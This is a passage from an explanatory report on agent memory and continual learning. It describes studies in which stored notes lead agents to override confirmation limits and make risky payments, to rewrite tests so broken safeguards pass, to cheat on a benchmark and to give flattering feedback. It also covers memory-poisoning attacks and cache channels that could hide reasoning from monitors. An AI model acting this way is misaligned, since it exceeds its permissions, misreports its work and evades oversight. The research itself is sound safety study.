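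Testing each lesson before storing it helps, and Cheng and colleagues give a simple condition for when the tests are good enough. Let p be the probability that a proposed lesson is helpful, G the average gain from a helpful lesson, and L the average loss from a harmful one. If the tests let through a share α of helpful lessons and a share β of harmful ones, the agent improves on average when

p α G > (1 − p) β L.

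Suppose 30% of proposed lessons each raise an agent's score by 2 points, and the rest each lower it by 4. If 80% of the helpful lessons pass the tests, the score will rise overall only if fewer than about 17% of the harmful ones also pass.

Stricter tests also reject useful lessons. In the 27 longer runs, Cheng and colleagues tried a looser rule that accepted any skill that raised the average on one set of tests without lowering it for earlier families. With a separate skill for each family, the looser rule accepted 287 skills, and the agent scored 0.953 on the final tests, compared with 0.862 under the strict rule. But 11 of those skills, each in a different run, lowered the agent's next score. A company that cares only about average performance would choose the looser rule, but a hospital might not if a temporary setback meant a week of wrong doses.

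### When notes conflict or go out of date

Notes can contradict each other, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules in a user's files. Conflicts arise when an agent adds a new note without removing the old one it contradicts, but overwriting the old note erases the record of what used to be true and why. An agent may also retrieve a new fact without noticing that it makes an old belief false. For example, it may learn that a customer has moved to Canada and still calculate her tax at the old rate.

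OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in 2024. ChatGPT saved notes only during conversations, usually after a clear cue from the user, and many became outdated. Someone who had asked for a restaurant in Singapore might still get Singapore restaurants after flying home. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, a background process that reviews many past conversations and keeps the memory up to date. After a trip, the process replaces "You're going to Singapore in July" with a note that the user went.

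Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports results from OpenAI's own internal tests. The 2026 memory system recalled facts correctly 82.8% of the time, up from 67.9% for the 2025 system. It followed users' preferences 71.3% of the time, up from 55.3%, so it still failed in more than a quarter of those cases.

Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming" for a similar process that tidies the memories of agents built on its platform. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that an agent's notes accumulate duplicates and contradictions because the agent writes them piecemeal as it works. A dream reads the notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set that merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. It leaves the old notes unchanged, so the developer can return to them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers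 can review the changes before they take effect or let the process update the memory automatically.

An older note can still be correct after a newer one contradicts it. If the billing company brings back its old invoice format for one customer, each note is correct for different customers, and a process that keeps only the newer one will mishandle some invoices. The banking agent's branching rules handle this better because they record what distinguishes the two cases.

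### Agents that rewrite their own tools and scaffold

An agent can also store a lesson as code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved programs for tasks it had mastered and reused them later. A coding agent could do the same with a script that sets up a test database. Code has an advantage over a written note because the agent can run it to see whether it works before relying on it.

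Some agents also edit the scaffold that runs them. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that worked on its own code. Each version attempted a set of benchmark tasks, and the best version so far then made the next round of changes. The share of problems solved rose from 17% to 53% on a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. This result is now old for a fast-moving field, and it came from tasks that a program could mark. It is therefore weak evidence of how well agents would learn from customers, whose feedback is often late or mistaken.

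Cheng and colleagues mention several later systems that differ from SICA partly in how they decide which changes to keep. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of the self-edited agents it has produced. Two systems from 2026 build on this idea. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares different lines of descent, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators along with the agents. Changing the evaluators may keep the agents from exploiting a fixed test, but then a rising score is not enough to show that the agents have improved.

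An agent doesn't have to retrieve a change to its scaffold, but the change affects every task, as the shared skill did in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. For example, a new search tool that speeds up work on small projects could slow down work on large ones. The developer therefore has to test a scaffold change more widely than a note the agent opens for only one project.

### Can lessons build on one another?

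The 2026 studies contain little evidence that agents build on stored lessons the way people use fractions to learn algebra. In the banking experiment, by the last tasks of the first round, the agent had notes from nearly all the others. Yet it did about as well in that round as the agent without memory, so lessons from one task apparently did little to help with the rest. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is responsible, because each task depends mostly on its own rule.

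Cheng and colleagues' agent accumulated 63 skills, each the first for its family, but it never improved one. In the 17 cases where the agent returned to a family that already had a skill, no proposed replacement passed the tests. Agents that learned throughout the run scored 0.041 higher on the final tests than agents that waited until the last round to write their skills. This may be only because they had more chances to get a skill accepted, since the agents that waited ended up with only 34 skills.

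Lessons seem more likely to build on one another when they are stored as code. One program can call another, and an agent that gives itself a better editing tool can use it to make its next change. SICA's design depends on this, although we can't tell from a rising score alone whether earlier improvements made later ones easier or were just unrelated fixes.

Building on earlier lessons also carries errors forward. If an agent derives a plan from ten stored lessons, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If the agent kept a link from each lesson to the sessions it came from, someone could trace a failed plan back to the faulty lesson. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that in existing systems general claims and skills often lose these links, and that new experience can't always correct what an agent concluded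 earlier.

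## Does text memory make agents less safe as it grows?

Text memory can make agents less safe as it grows, even though people can read, edit and delete the notes. In experiments from 2026, notes from ordinary work led agents to take risks they almost never took without memory. In other experiments, agents with most kinds of memory made more harmful mistakes as they stored more routine work.

An agent can apply an honest lesson to a situation it doesn't fit. A growing memory store can also return notes about the wrong person or year, and an outsider can plant a false entry in it. A filter for malicious text may catch some planted entries, but it won't catch an honest note used in the wrong context, because the note contains nothing malicious.

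### Honest lessons in the wrong place

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An agent first did a harmless task for a scripted user and wrote a note about it. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session and set a different task, where the right behaviour didn't depend on the note. They also ran the second task without memory, so they could attribute any difference to the note.

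In one experiment, agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agents then faced 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of them, an agent that looked at the situation would find a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but the agent could find the problem by running an optional check.

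One agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given permission to delete some benchmark results without asking first. It saved a note to memory that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." Later, a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The agent never applied the configuration in ten runs without memory, but did so every time, without comment, when it had the note.

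The permission came only from coding chores, but it carried over to everyday tasks such as cancelling a care visit. The user's remark "you should prioritize speed here" had a similar effect. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to the task at hand. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51–72% of runs, compared with less than 1% without memory.

Another experiment is much like the billing project with its twelve out-of-date tests. Agents repaired ten tests that no longer matched correct code, and kept a note as they worked. They then met 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was broken. In one, a permission check gave administrator rights to any role it didn't recognise. The agents couldn't change the code, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem. Instead, many changed the test so that it passed.

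The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of software tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited agents from modifying the tests. The table shows how often each Claude model misbehaved without memory and with its own notes.

| Model | Unsafe action on everyday tasks | Hiding a broken safeguard | Cheating on ImpossibleBench |
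|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% → 79% | 11% → 78% | up 4 points |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% → 58% | 12% → 77% | up 19 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% | up 16 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% → 16% | 5% → 41% | 29% → 74% |
| Fable 5 | 1% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 18% → 19% |

GPT-5.6 hid 36% of the broken safeguards when it had no memory and 96% when it had notes. It declined to finish almost all the ImpossibleBench runs, so the researchers couldn't compare its cheating rates.

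In 79% of the cases where an agent with notes hid a defect, it changed the test's expected answer to match the faulty output. The same repair had been correct in the earlier sessions, but here it means the test will fail if somebody later fixes the code. No Claude agent deleted a test or an assertion after the ten repairs, so a program that looks for missing tests would not have caught them hiding defects.

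Newer models were not reliably safer. Opus 4.8 took fewer unsafe actions than Opus 4.7, but memory increased its cheating on ImpossibleBench far more than it increased Opus 4.7's. Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study, had a cheating rate that barely changed on the headline measure, which counts runs that hit a message limit as honest. Among the runs it finished, the rate rose from 22% to 34%.

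Notes also distorted feedback. Some users had asked for kindness after a painful event and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurt them. With notes from those conversations, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. It also missed errors in 29% of incorrect math solutions, up from 22%. Other users had described how lenient feedback had harmed them. With notes from these users, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

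These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in real use, because Liang and colleagues wrote the first sessions and chose later tasks that lay outside what each note should cover. The test-repair results also come from only six sequences of notes per model. Opus 4.8 hid 7%, 8%, 41% and 18% of defects after one, five, ten and fifteen repair sessions, so the 41% in the table may be largely due to the wording of a few notes. The comparison with no memory still shows that an honest note can cause the behaviour, and the effect appears in several models and kinds of work.

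### Writing the note and using it

A lesson can become too broad when the agent writes it down or when the agent uses it. Liang and colleagues define three sets of situations. The set sc(H) contains the situations in which the original session H justifies the lesson, sc(m) contains those that the wording of memory m covers, and sc_π(m) contains those in which agent π acts on the memory. The agent makes a writing error if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). It makes a reading error if sc_π(m) includes situations outside both sc(H) and sc(m).

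In the billing project, a note that said "ignore failing tests" would be a writing error. If the note says "ignore failures in the old invoice tests" and the agent also ignores the double-charging test, the agent has made a reading error.

Errors in writing the notes were common. A model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes broader than the instructions behind them, by about two levels on a five-level scale. To test agents without the note-writing step, the researchers gave them a full transcript of the first session. The transcript records the original limits, so any harm it causes must come from how the agents read it.

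Transcripts usually did less harm than notes. On the everyday tasks in which the agent should have asked the user, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 34% of runs with a transcript and 79% with a note. In the test-repair experiment, Sonnet 5 hid 1% of defects with transcripts and 82% with notes. But when the task was to apply a batch of decisions marked as already reviewed, one of which was harmful, transcripts did as much harm as notes, and Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either.

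We can't subtract one rate from the other to find the share of harm that came from writing the notes. A note is short and reads like an instruction, so an agent may overapply it even when it is carefully worded. Notes the judge rated relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower permission notes than the Claude models, but its unsafe actions still increased. A reviewer who approves a note because it sounds narrow could therefore badly misjudge what the agent will do with it.

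Some agents saw the problem and went ahead anyway. In the permission case, Opus 4.7 rewrote the test to accept deletion by an unknown role, then mentioned in its final message that the code had a real security bug. In one ImpossibleBench run, Opus 4.8 observed that the task differed from the ones in its notes and left the test alone. After its submission failed, it decided that the notes applied after all and edited the test. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

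### Does more memory mean more harm?

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents become less safe as they accumulate ordinary memories, with no attacker involved. In the paper's example, a medical practice's assistant stores notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's records and uses them in its reply. This leaks private information even though each step works as designed.

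Counting mistakes over time is not enough to show whether agents become less safe as their text memory grows. In one experiment, email agents with and without memory processed messages from the energy company Enron as it approached collapse. Both kinds of agent accumulated mistakes, partly because the emails became more sensitive.

They therefore kept the test messages fixed and varied only the memory. They loaded an agent with the first ℓ interactions from a stream of work, gave it a fixed set T of 40 test messages, and prevented it from storing anything from the test. They repeated this with a longer history every 200 interactions. For a memory system a, they measured

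q_a(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ U_a(x, ℓ), summed over the messages x in T.

U_a(x, ℓ) is 1 if the agent replies unsafely with memory but safely without it, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. Otherwise it is 0.

The researchers tested eight memory systems on the Enron emails and on two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registrar's office. The rate generally rose as the history grew. On the invented streams, systems that searched widely through old material reached roughly 30–50%. A system that kept only the most recent items stayed at about 10–20%, which makes sense because its store doesn't grow. Shuffling the interactions changed the size of the effect for some systems but didn't remove it, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

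Systems that retrieved summaries also tended to do worse, because a summary can combine separate facts into a claim that none of them supports. In one case, the sources listed severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. In the summary, these amounts became a range for European staff, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

The rates themselves are probably too high. Part of the testing used messages on which at least one memory system had already failed, although a random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the replies was also too strict. In an audit, a human reviewer agreed with only 81 of its 161 judgements that a reply was unsafe because of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on the length of the history and so can't create the trend. That may not hold for cases where the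 judge mistakes a person's own records for somebody else's, because a fuller store gives it more chances to make that mistake.

A separate experiment did not need the judge, because it used unique credential values and a program could detect any leak with certainty. The agents worked on a developer's computer and read their memory directly from plain files, without a search system. Each agent had a note describing a workflow it had used before, such as a health check, and following the note carelessly could expose a password or other credential. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer work to the memory.

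Leaks increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, although the numbers are small. GPT-5.4's leaks reached two of the 20 test tasks (10%) on one platform and six (30%) on the other. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

The two kinds of memory seem to fail differently as they grow. A larger searchable store gives the agent more chances to retrieve something that belongs in a different context. In the plain-file experiment, the risky note stayed the same, but the agent became more likely to follow it uncritically as the file grew. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew the agent's attention away from safety instructions and made work near credentials seem routine, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

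The content of a memory can affect an agent's behavior even when its length stays the same. *The Memory Curse in LLM Agents* tested seven models in four repeated games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. A longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation recovered when the researchers replaced the history with equally long, invented records of cooperation. Limiting the size of a memory store may therefore do little if the remaining content still leads the agent to behave badly.

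### Can a monitor catch bad retrievals?

A harmful memory has to reach the agent before it can affect a reply, so Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the request and the retrieved items before the agent writes anything. It checks whether the people and details in the items match those in the request, how old each item is, and how closely it resembles the request.

The monitor caught 97% of violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar stream, but it also raised many false alarms. Only about 54% of its medical alarms and 40% of its registrar alarms were correct, based on a calculation from the published averages. Those figures are rough because they depend on the same strict judge.

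After an alarm, a system could remove the suspicious items, answer without memory, or ask a person to check. The researchers measured only how well the monitor predicted violations, so we don't know how much less useful an agent would be if it acted on every alarm. The monitor also seems less suited to the errors in *The Memory Trap*, because a note about test repairs looks relevant when a test fails, while another patient's record visibly doesn't match the task.

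### Planted memories

Memory poisoning means putting false or harmful material into an agent's memory so that it affects the agent later. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or its memory files, because the agent may save something from a web page, a document or a stranger's message as if it were an ordinary lesson. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, points out that memory poisoning turns an attack on one session into a lasting problem. In a trace from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, an entry planted in the first session was still reaching the agent before the twentieth. The same paper shows a harmful entry reaching an agent through a link from a harmless fact, although the search hadn't selected that entry.

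*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Without defences, the models followed the planted memory in 55–67% of cases. Checking entries as they were written to memory worked fairly well against single, openly harmful entries. It often failed when several harmless-looking entries did damage together, or when an entry had no effect until a particular situation arose. A stricter check would also reject many honest notes, because each of these entries looks like an honest note on its own.

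Telling the model to be careful helps only sometimes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that simple defences in the prompt made some attacks less successful in certain settings but had clear limits.

### What summaries throw away

Agents often summarise their notes to save space, and the summary can keep a claim while dropping its source, its date and any sign of doubt. The agent then cannot tell whether the claim is a rumour or a checked fact, and a reviewer who doubts it cannot see from the summary who made it or when.

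Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied this in an agent that decides who may use a company's systems. In one test, somebody mentions early in a conversation that Alice has administrator rights, which she later loses in a session the agent never sees. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, both stored her role as a plain fact, with nothing to show that it might be out of date. The agent then granted every request that Alice was no longer entitled to make, which made up 69% of all requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the original conversation included the correction, both products updated the memory and the agent granted none of those requests.

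The agents responded mainly to how confidently the memory was worded. They granted every request that an administrator would be allowed to make when the memory falsely listed Alice as an administrator, but far fewer when it listed her as "probably" an administrator. For most models, adding that the claim came from a user made little difference.

Kwon also tried marking the memory as unverified, which reduced wrongful approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped them completely, but only because the agent referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When the agent could check a reliable staff directory, the three models in that test made every decision correctly. The study is small, with 16 decisions per product in the test of Alice's outdated role. Its directory was also always right, while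 a real company's directory might be as out of date as the agent's memory.

Other reports also find warnings helpful but insufficient. AAIF's *your agents memory is a software supply chain* describes a test by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored text came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

The system has to preserve information about the source before it summarises. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering by source afterwards fails because the summary has already lost that information. Readable source labels weren't enough either, since agents could still act on harmful content that carried a label. The paper's solution also checks, when the agent acts, whether the original source had the authority to permit the action.

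Ordinary software bugs can also remove this information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that its program for merging guidelines copied only a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the others, including each guideline's support count. An automatic test now checks that merging preserves these fields.

### What readable memory still offers

Readable memory is most useful once somebody suspects a problem, because a reviewer can look for the entry responsible and remove only that. *MemAudit* (2026) automates part of this search, but only after somebody has noticed harm. It can miss malicious entries when an attacker has planted many of them, and a version that removes entries too readily could erase unusual but legitimate memories.

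Being able to read the notes gives much less protection before anything goes wrong. If a company's agents write thousands of notes a day, there may be nobody reading them, and anyone who does may see only sensible entries. The narrow notes in *The Memory Trap* would probably have passed review. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each memory with its scope, and asking the user before an agent relies on a remembered preference to take an irreversible action. They didn't test either idea, and their results suggest that recording the scope may not be enough by itself.

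A better use of readable memory is to test what it does. A developer can run an agent with and without a note and compare the results, both on the same task and on tasks the note was never meant to cover. This works well for a single note. When several notes do harm only together, removing any one of them stops the harm, so the developer may blame a note that is harmless by itself. If two notes can each cause the harm alone, removing one changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Gao and colleagues therefore also remove notes in pairs, which adds 45 comparisons for an agent that has loaded ten notes.

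## What do long contexts and stored activations add?

A note keeps only what the agent chose to write down. If the full record of a project stays in the context window, the agent can reread the exact words of a permission and see that it covered one old to-do file. A system can also store the model's activations and load them later instead of the text.

### Learning inside the context window

Suppose a user shows a model three supplier invoices with the account code for each and asks for the code of a fourth. A capable model will usually pick up the pattern. If it gets one wrong and the user replies that freight goes under 410, it will probably code the next freight bill correctly.

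This in-context learning becomes continual learning when the context lasts. A personal assistant that handled 30,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in about a month. To continue, the scaffold has to compact the context, deleting older material and often replacing it with a summary. What the model learned from that material then lasts only until a round of compaction drops it.

Reading the full record can work better than relying on notes made from it. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) cites a test of 97 questions about past conversations, in which GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it read the whole history, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own memory feature, scored 57.7%. The paper also cites an opposite result from the memory company Zep, which reported 71.2% for its retrieval system and 60.2% for GPT-4o reading about 115,000 tokens of history. The histories in the 97-question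 test were only three to six sessions long, and a model is more likely to overlook something in a longer history. GPT-4o is an old model and Zep was testing its own product, so neither result is strong evidence about current systems.

In-context learning may also help when developers do update the weights. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan tests the idea that a model that can infer its task from context needs less extensive weight changes, and so forgets less.

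People can read a long context just as they can read notes, but a million tokens would take about 50 hours at 250 words a minute.

### The key-value cache and its cost

For each token it reads, every layer of a typical language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, the layer computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the earlier keys. It then takes an average of the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match the query best. For token *i*, with lists of length *d*, the result is

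y_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j, where w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_t exp(q_i · k_t / √d),

and both sums run over the tokens up to and including *i*. Later tokens never affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the system can save these instead of recomputing them for every new word. The saved lists are the key-value cache.

Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The cost of the cache is

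bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 is for one key and one value. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. That gives 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token. A million tokens need about 328 GB, more than twice the 141 GB that the model's own weights take up. The text itself would fit in about 4.5 MB.

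Llama already saves space by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Newer designs save more, as these figures from Kfir and Kfir show. The models also differ in size, so the design doesn't account for all of the difference in space.

| Model | What it keeps | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Keys and values in all 80 layers | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | A compressed form of the keys and values in all 61 layers | 70 GB |
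| Kimi Linear | An entry for each token in 7 layers, and a state of fixed size in the other 20 | 8 GB, plus the fixed part |

Other models limit how far back some layers can attend. In Meta's Muse Glimmer, three of every four layers attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole context. *Cartridges++* (2026), a paper on compressing caches, lists other methods, such as storing each number less precisely, sharing keys and values between layers, and dropping tokens that seem unimportant.

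Kfir and Kfir propose saving a cache for each of a user's sessions, so that the model wouldn't have to process the session again whenever a question came up. At 30,000 tokens a day, a year of caches would take 3.59 TB with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with about 49 MB for the text. Reloading a cache should give the same answer as rereading the session, so it adds speed but no new knowledge. A cache also works only with the model that produced it, so their design keeps the text as the permanent record. They haven't built the system, and their figures are calculations.

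### Cartridges: training a smaller cache

A developer can also train a cache to do the work of a much larger one. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, do this for a fixed set of documents:

1. They split the documents into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. One copy of the model reads a chunk and writes a question or request about it, and another copy answers with the same chunk in view. This produces a large set of synthetic conversations.
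3. They create a small cache and fill it with the keys and values from the start of the documents. For each conversation, they compare the model's predictions with the chunk in view to its predictions with only the small cache. They then adjust the numbers in the cache to reduce the KL divergence between the two. The model's weights stay frozen.
4. When a user asks about the documents, the system loads the finished cache, called a cartridge, ahead of the question.

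The synthetic conversations were essential, because with a cache trained on the raw text, the model could recite that text almost perfectly using 107 times less memory but handled other kinds of question badly. Starting training from the opening of the documents, rather than from random numbers, raised accuracy from 29.9% to 55.3% on LongHealth, a set of questions about medical records.

Across their benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average. They used up to 10 times less on LongHealth and up to 100 times less on questions about research papers. Cartridges can also hold documents too long for the model to read at once. The researchers made one from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model with a 128,000-token window. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 points higher on a standard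 measure of translation quality than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context.

These models were small, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and training one good cartridge for the larger model took about half an hour on eight high-end chips. That much computation makes sense for a manual that thousands of sessions will use, but not for something an agent has just learned.

The follow-up *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections, but not to an agent's own experience. *KEEP* (2026) comes closer to continual learning. For an agent that plans physical tasks, it stores memories as ordinary, untrained caches and loads only the relevant ones. These caches hold the agent's memory as activations, but they lack the compression that makes cartridges efficient to use.

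A cartridge is easy to delete, and it also seems to disturb unrelated abilities less than a weight update does. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored material in an adapter, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7 to 45.3 as the adapter grew to about 1 GB. With the same material in a cartridge of similar size, the score fell only to 54.3. They didn't test whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

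A tester who has the source documents can check a cartridge by comparing the model's answers when it uses the cartridge with its answers when the documents are in the context window. This reveals errors only on the questions the tester asks. If another company supplied the cartridge, the tester may not know whether that company made it from the documents it names.

### A cache can hold more than its text

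A cache computed from a known passage can contain information from outside that passage. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes prompts that gave a model a name and then a passage. The system saved only the passage's part of the cache, but the model could sometimes produce the name when it later used that part. The model had computed the passage's keys and values with the name in its context, so they contained some information about the name. The paper mentions this only briefly and doesn't measure how often it happens.

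*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) measured a similar effect in five open-weight models that had no special training. Each model saw a secret code followed by filler text, and the cache kept only the latest 512 positions. Just after the code's own entry dropped out of the cache, Muse Glimmer picked the right code from four options in 100% of trials and Mistral 7B in 97%. The smallest model did so in 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The code was only a few tokens outside the window, so these results don't show that information survives for long.

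The effect can matter for reasoning. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise each block of their reasoning and then drop the block, while keeping the summary's cache entries. Their 8-billion-weight model solved 66.1% of problems from a mathematics competition, but 50.8% when the researchers recomputed the cache from the same summaries without the original blocks. They also hid a random five-digit passcode in one block and trained a small network to read it from the cache. The network recovered 60–70% of the digits from the entries for that block's summary, compared with 10% by chance, even though the summary had nothing to do with the passcode.

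A reviewer who reads only the summaries would therefore miss some of what the model is using. Developers have a financial reason to keep such caches, because recomputing them is expensive. Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give the cost. If a session runs to N tokens, the cache holds at most B, and each compaction keeps r, the model has to reread about

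N × r / (B − r)

tokens. For a million-token session with a limit of 100,000, keeping 20,000 tokens each time means rereading 250,000 in total. Keeping 80,000 means rereading four million. Carrying the old cache forward avoids all of this, and it made training 1.2 to 11.3 times faster in their experiments.

Penaloza and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to use the hidden information. They told a model its assigned fruit, had it write out numbers, and removed the assignment from the cache. With enough room in the cache, the model learned to name the fruit every time. It even learned to answer "television" when that was its assignment and the question listed only fruits. They rewarded the model for the right answer and did not have to design a hidden channel.

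Recomputing the cache from text that a reviewer has approved would close this channel. The drop in *MEMENTO* may exaggerate how much this would reduce performance, because the model had learned to rely on the cache it then lost. When Penaloza and colleagues trained coding agents with recomputed caches from the start, the agents solved 53.4% of a set of real software faults, compared with 52.7% for the best agents with carried-over caches. The main drawback of recomputing in that comparison was slower training.

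### Could an agent reason where nobody can see?

A model that can carry hidden information can't necessarily reason at length in secret. In a standard model, each layer works on the output of the layer below. When a later token uses a cached result, that result also moves up a layer, and after the top layer it can return to the bottom only as a token the model writes. A long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through written text, such as the working a model produces before its answer, which a monitor can read.

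*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. It gives an upper limit on the length of hidden reasoning, but it doesn't measure whether a model reasons honestly in the text it writes.

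Some kinds of activation memory would remove the limit. Suppose an agent could save the output of its top layer and feed it back into the bottom layer without writing anything. An 80-layer model that did this a thousand times would pass its work through 80,000 layers in a row, with no text for a monitor to read. In the billing project, the agent could work out why the double-charging test fails and how to hide the failure, and the log would show only the final edit. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if an agent could read and write an opaque memory this way, developers might no longer be able to rely on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

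Whether a system allows this depends mostly on its design, so developers can check before training it. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the measure that needs only the architecture, the training recipe and the deployment set-up. They found that, in open-weight models, opaque serial depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They want developers to report it for their own models.

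None of the deployed systems described here is known to have a memory that would allow unlimited hidden reasoning. Software that serves language models often reuses caches, but this doesn't send results from the top layer back to the bottom. Muse Glimmer can carry information past its context window, but its number of layers still limits its hidden reasoning. Developers publish too little about the architecture of closed products such as ChatGPT and Claude for outsiders to rule out such a memory.

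## How can a deployed model's weights be updated?

Notes, long contexts and stored activations all leave the model's weights unchanged. A developer can instead train the deployed model on its own experience, so that it can use what it learns without retrieving it or keeping it in the context window. The developer must choose where the learning signal comes from, which weights to change, and how often to change them.

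### Choosing a signal and a schedule

Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. A basic update is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A larger step learns more from each example but disturbs more of what the weights already hold.

The loss can be based on what users do, such as whether they keep an edit. It can also be based on the outcome of a task, such as whether the tests pass, or on a model's assessment of its own work. Any of these signals can be wrong. In the billing project, a user might keep faulty code because she hasn't noticed the fault, and correct code would fail the twelve out-of-date tests. A model that grades its own work may approve the mistakes it tends to make.

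Even a correct judgment of a session's outcome rarely shows which steps led to that outcome. If an agent fixes a bug in fifty steps but carelessly skips a test, rewarding the whole session also makes the agent more likely to skip tests again.

A developer can update the weights quickly using a few recent examples, but a sample that small is noisy. Waiting provides a larger batch, but some of it will come from an older version of the model and may not show what the current version gets wrong.

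### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to train an adapter. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA.

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67.1 million weights. In a rank-16 adapter, B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192, so together they contain 262,144 weights, 256 times fewer than W. Given an input x, the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). A reduces x to 16 numbers, and B turns those into a correction to the layer's 8,192 outputs.

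An adapter's low rank limits the variety of corrections it can learn, but not how strong or widespread their effects are. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a single low-rank update can change the model's behaviour everywhere.

A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model by adding BA to the original weights W. Merging leaves the model no larger than before, but the developer can then remove the update only by subtracting the same BA or restoring a saved copy of W.

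Adapters are already in commercial use. Google lets customers of its Vertex AI platform adapt Gemini models with LoRA, according to Transformer. But a customer who trains an adapter once on a chosen set of documents still has a fixed model.

### Protecting what the model already knows

Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, discourages training from moving weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

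L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

θ_i* is the value of weight i before the update. F_i uses the Fisher information to estimate how sensitive the model's old predictions are to that weight. A larger λ protects old abilities more strongly but makes new ones harder to learn.

The two-weight network that illustrated catastrophic forgetting also shows a weakness of this method. Task A needs *a* + *b* = 2, the network starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and task B needs *a* = 3. Both weights matter equally for A, so the penalty pulls both towards 1. If the penalty is as strong as the new loss, training minimises

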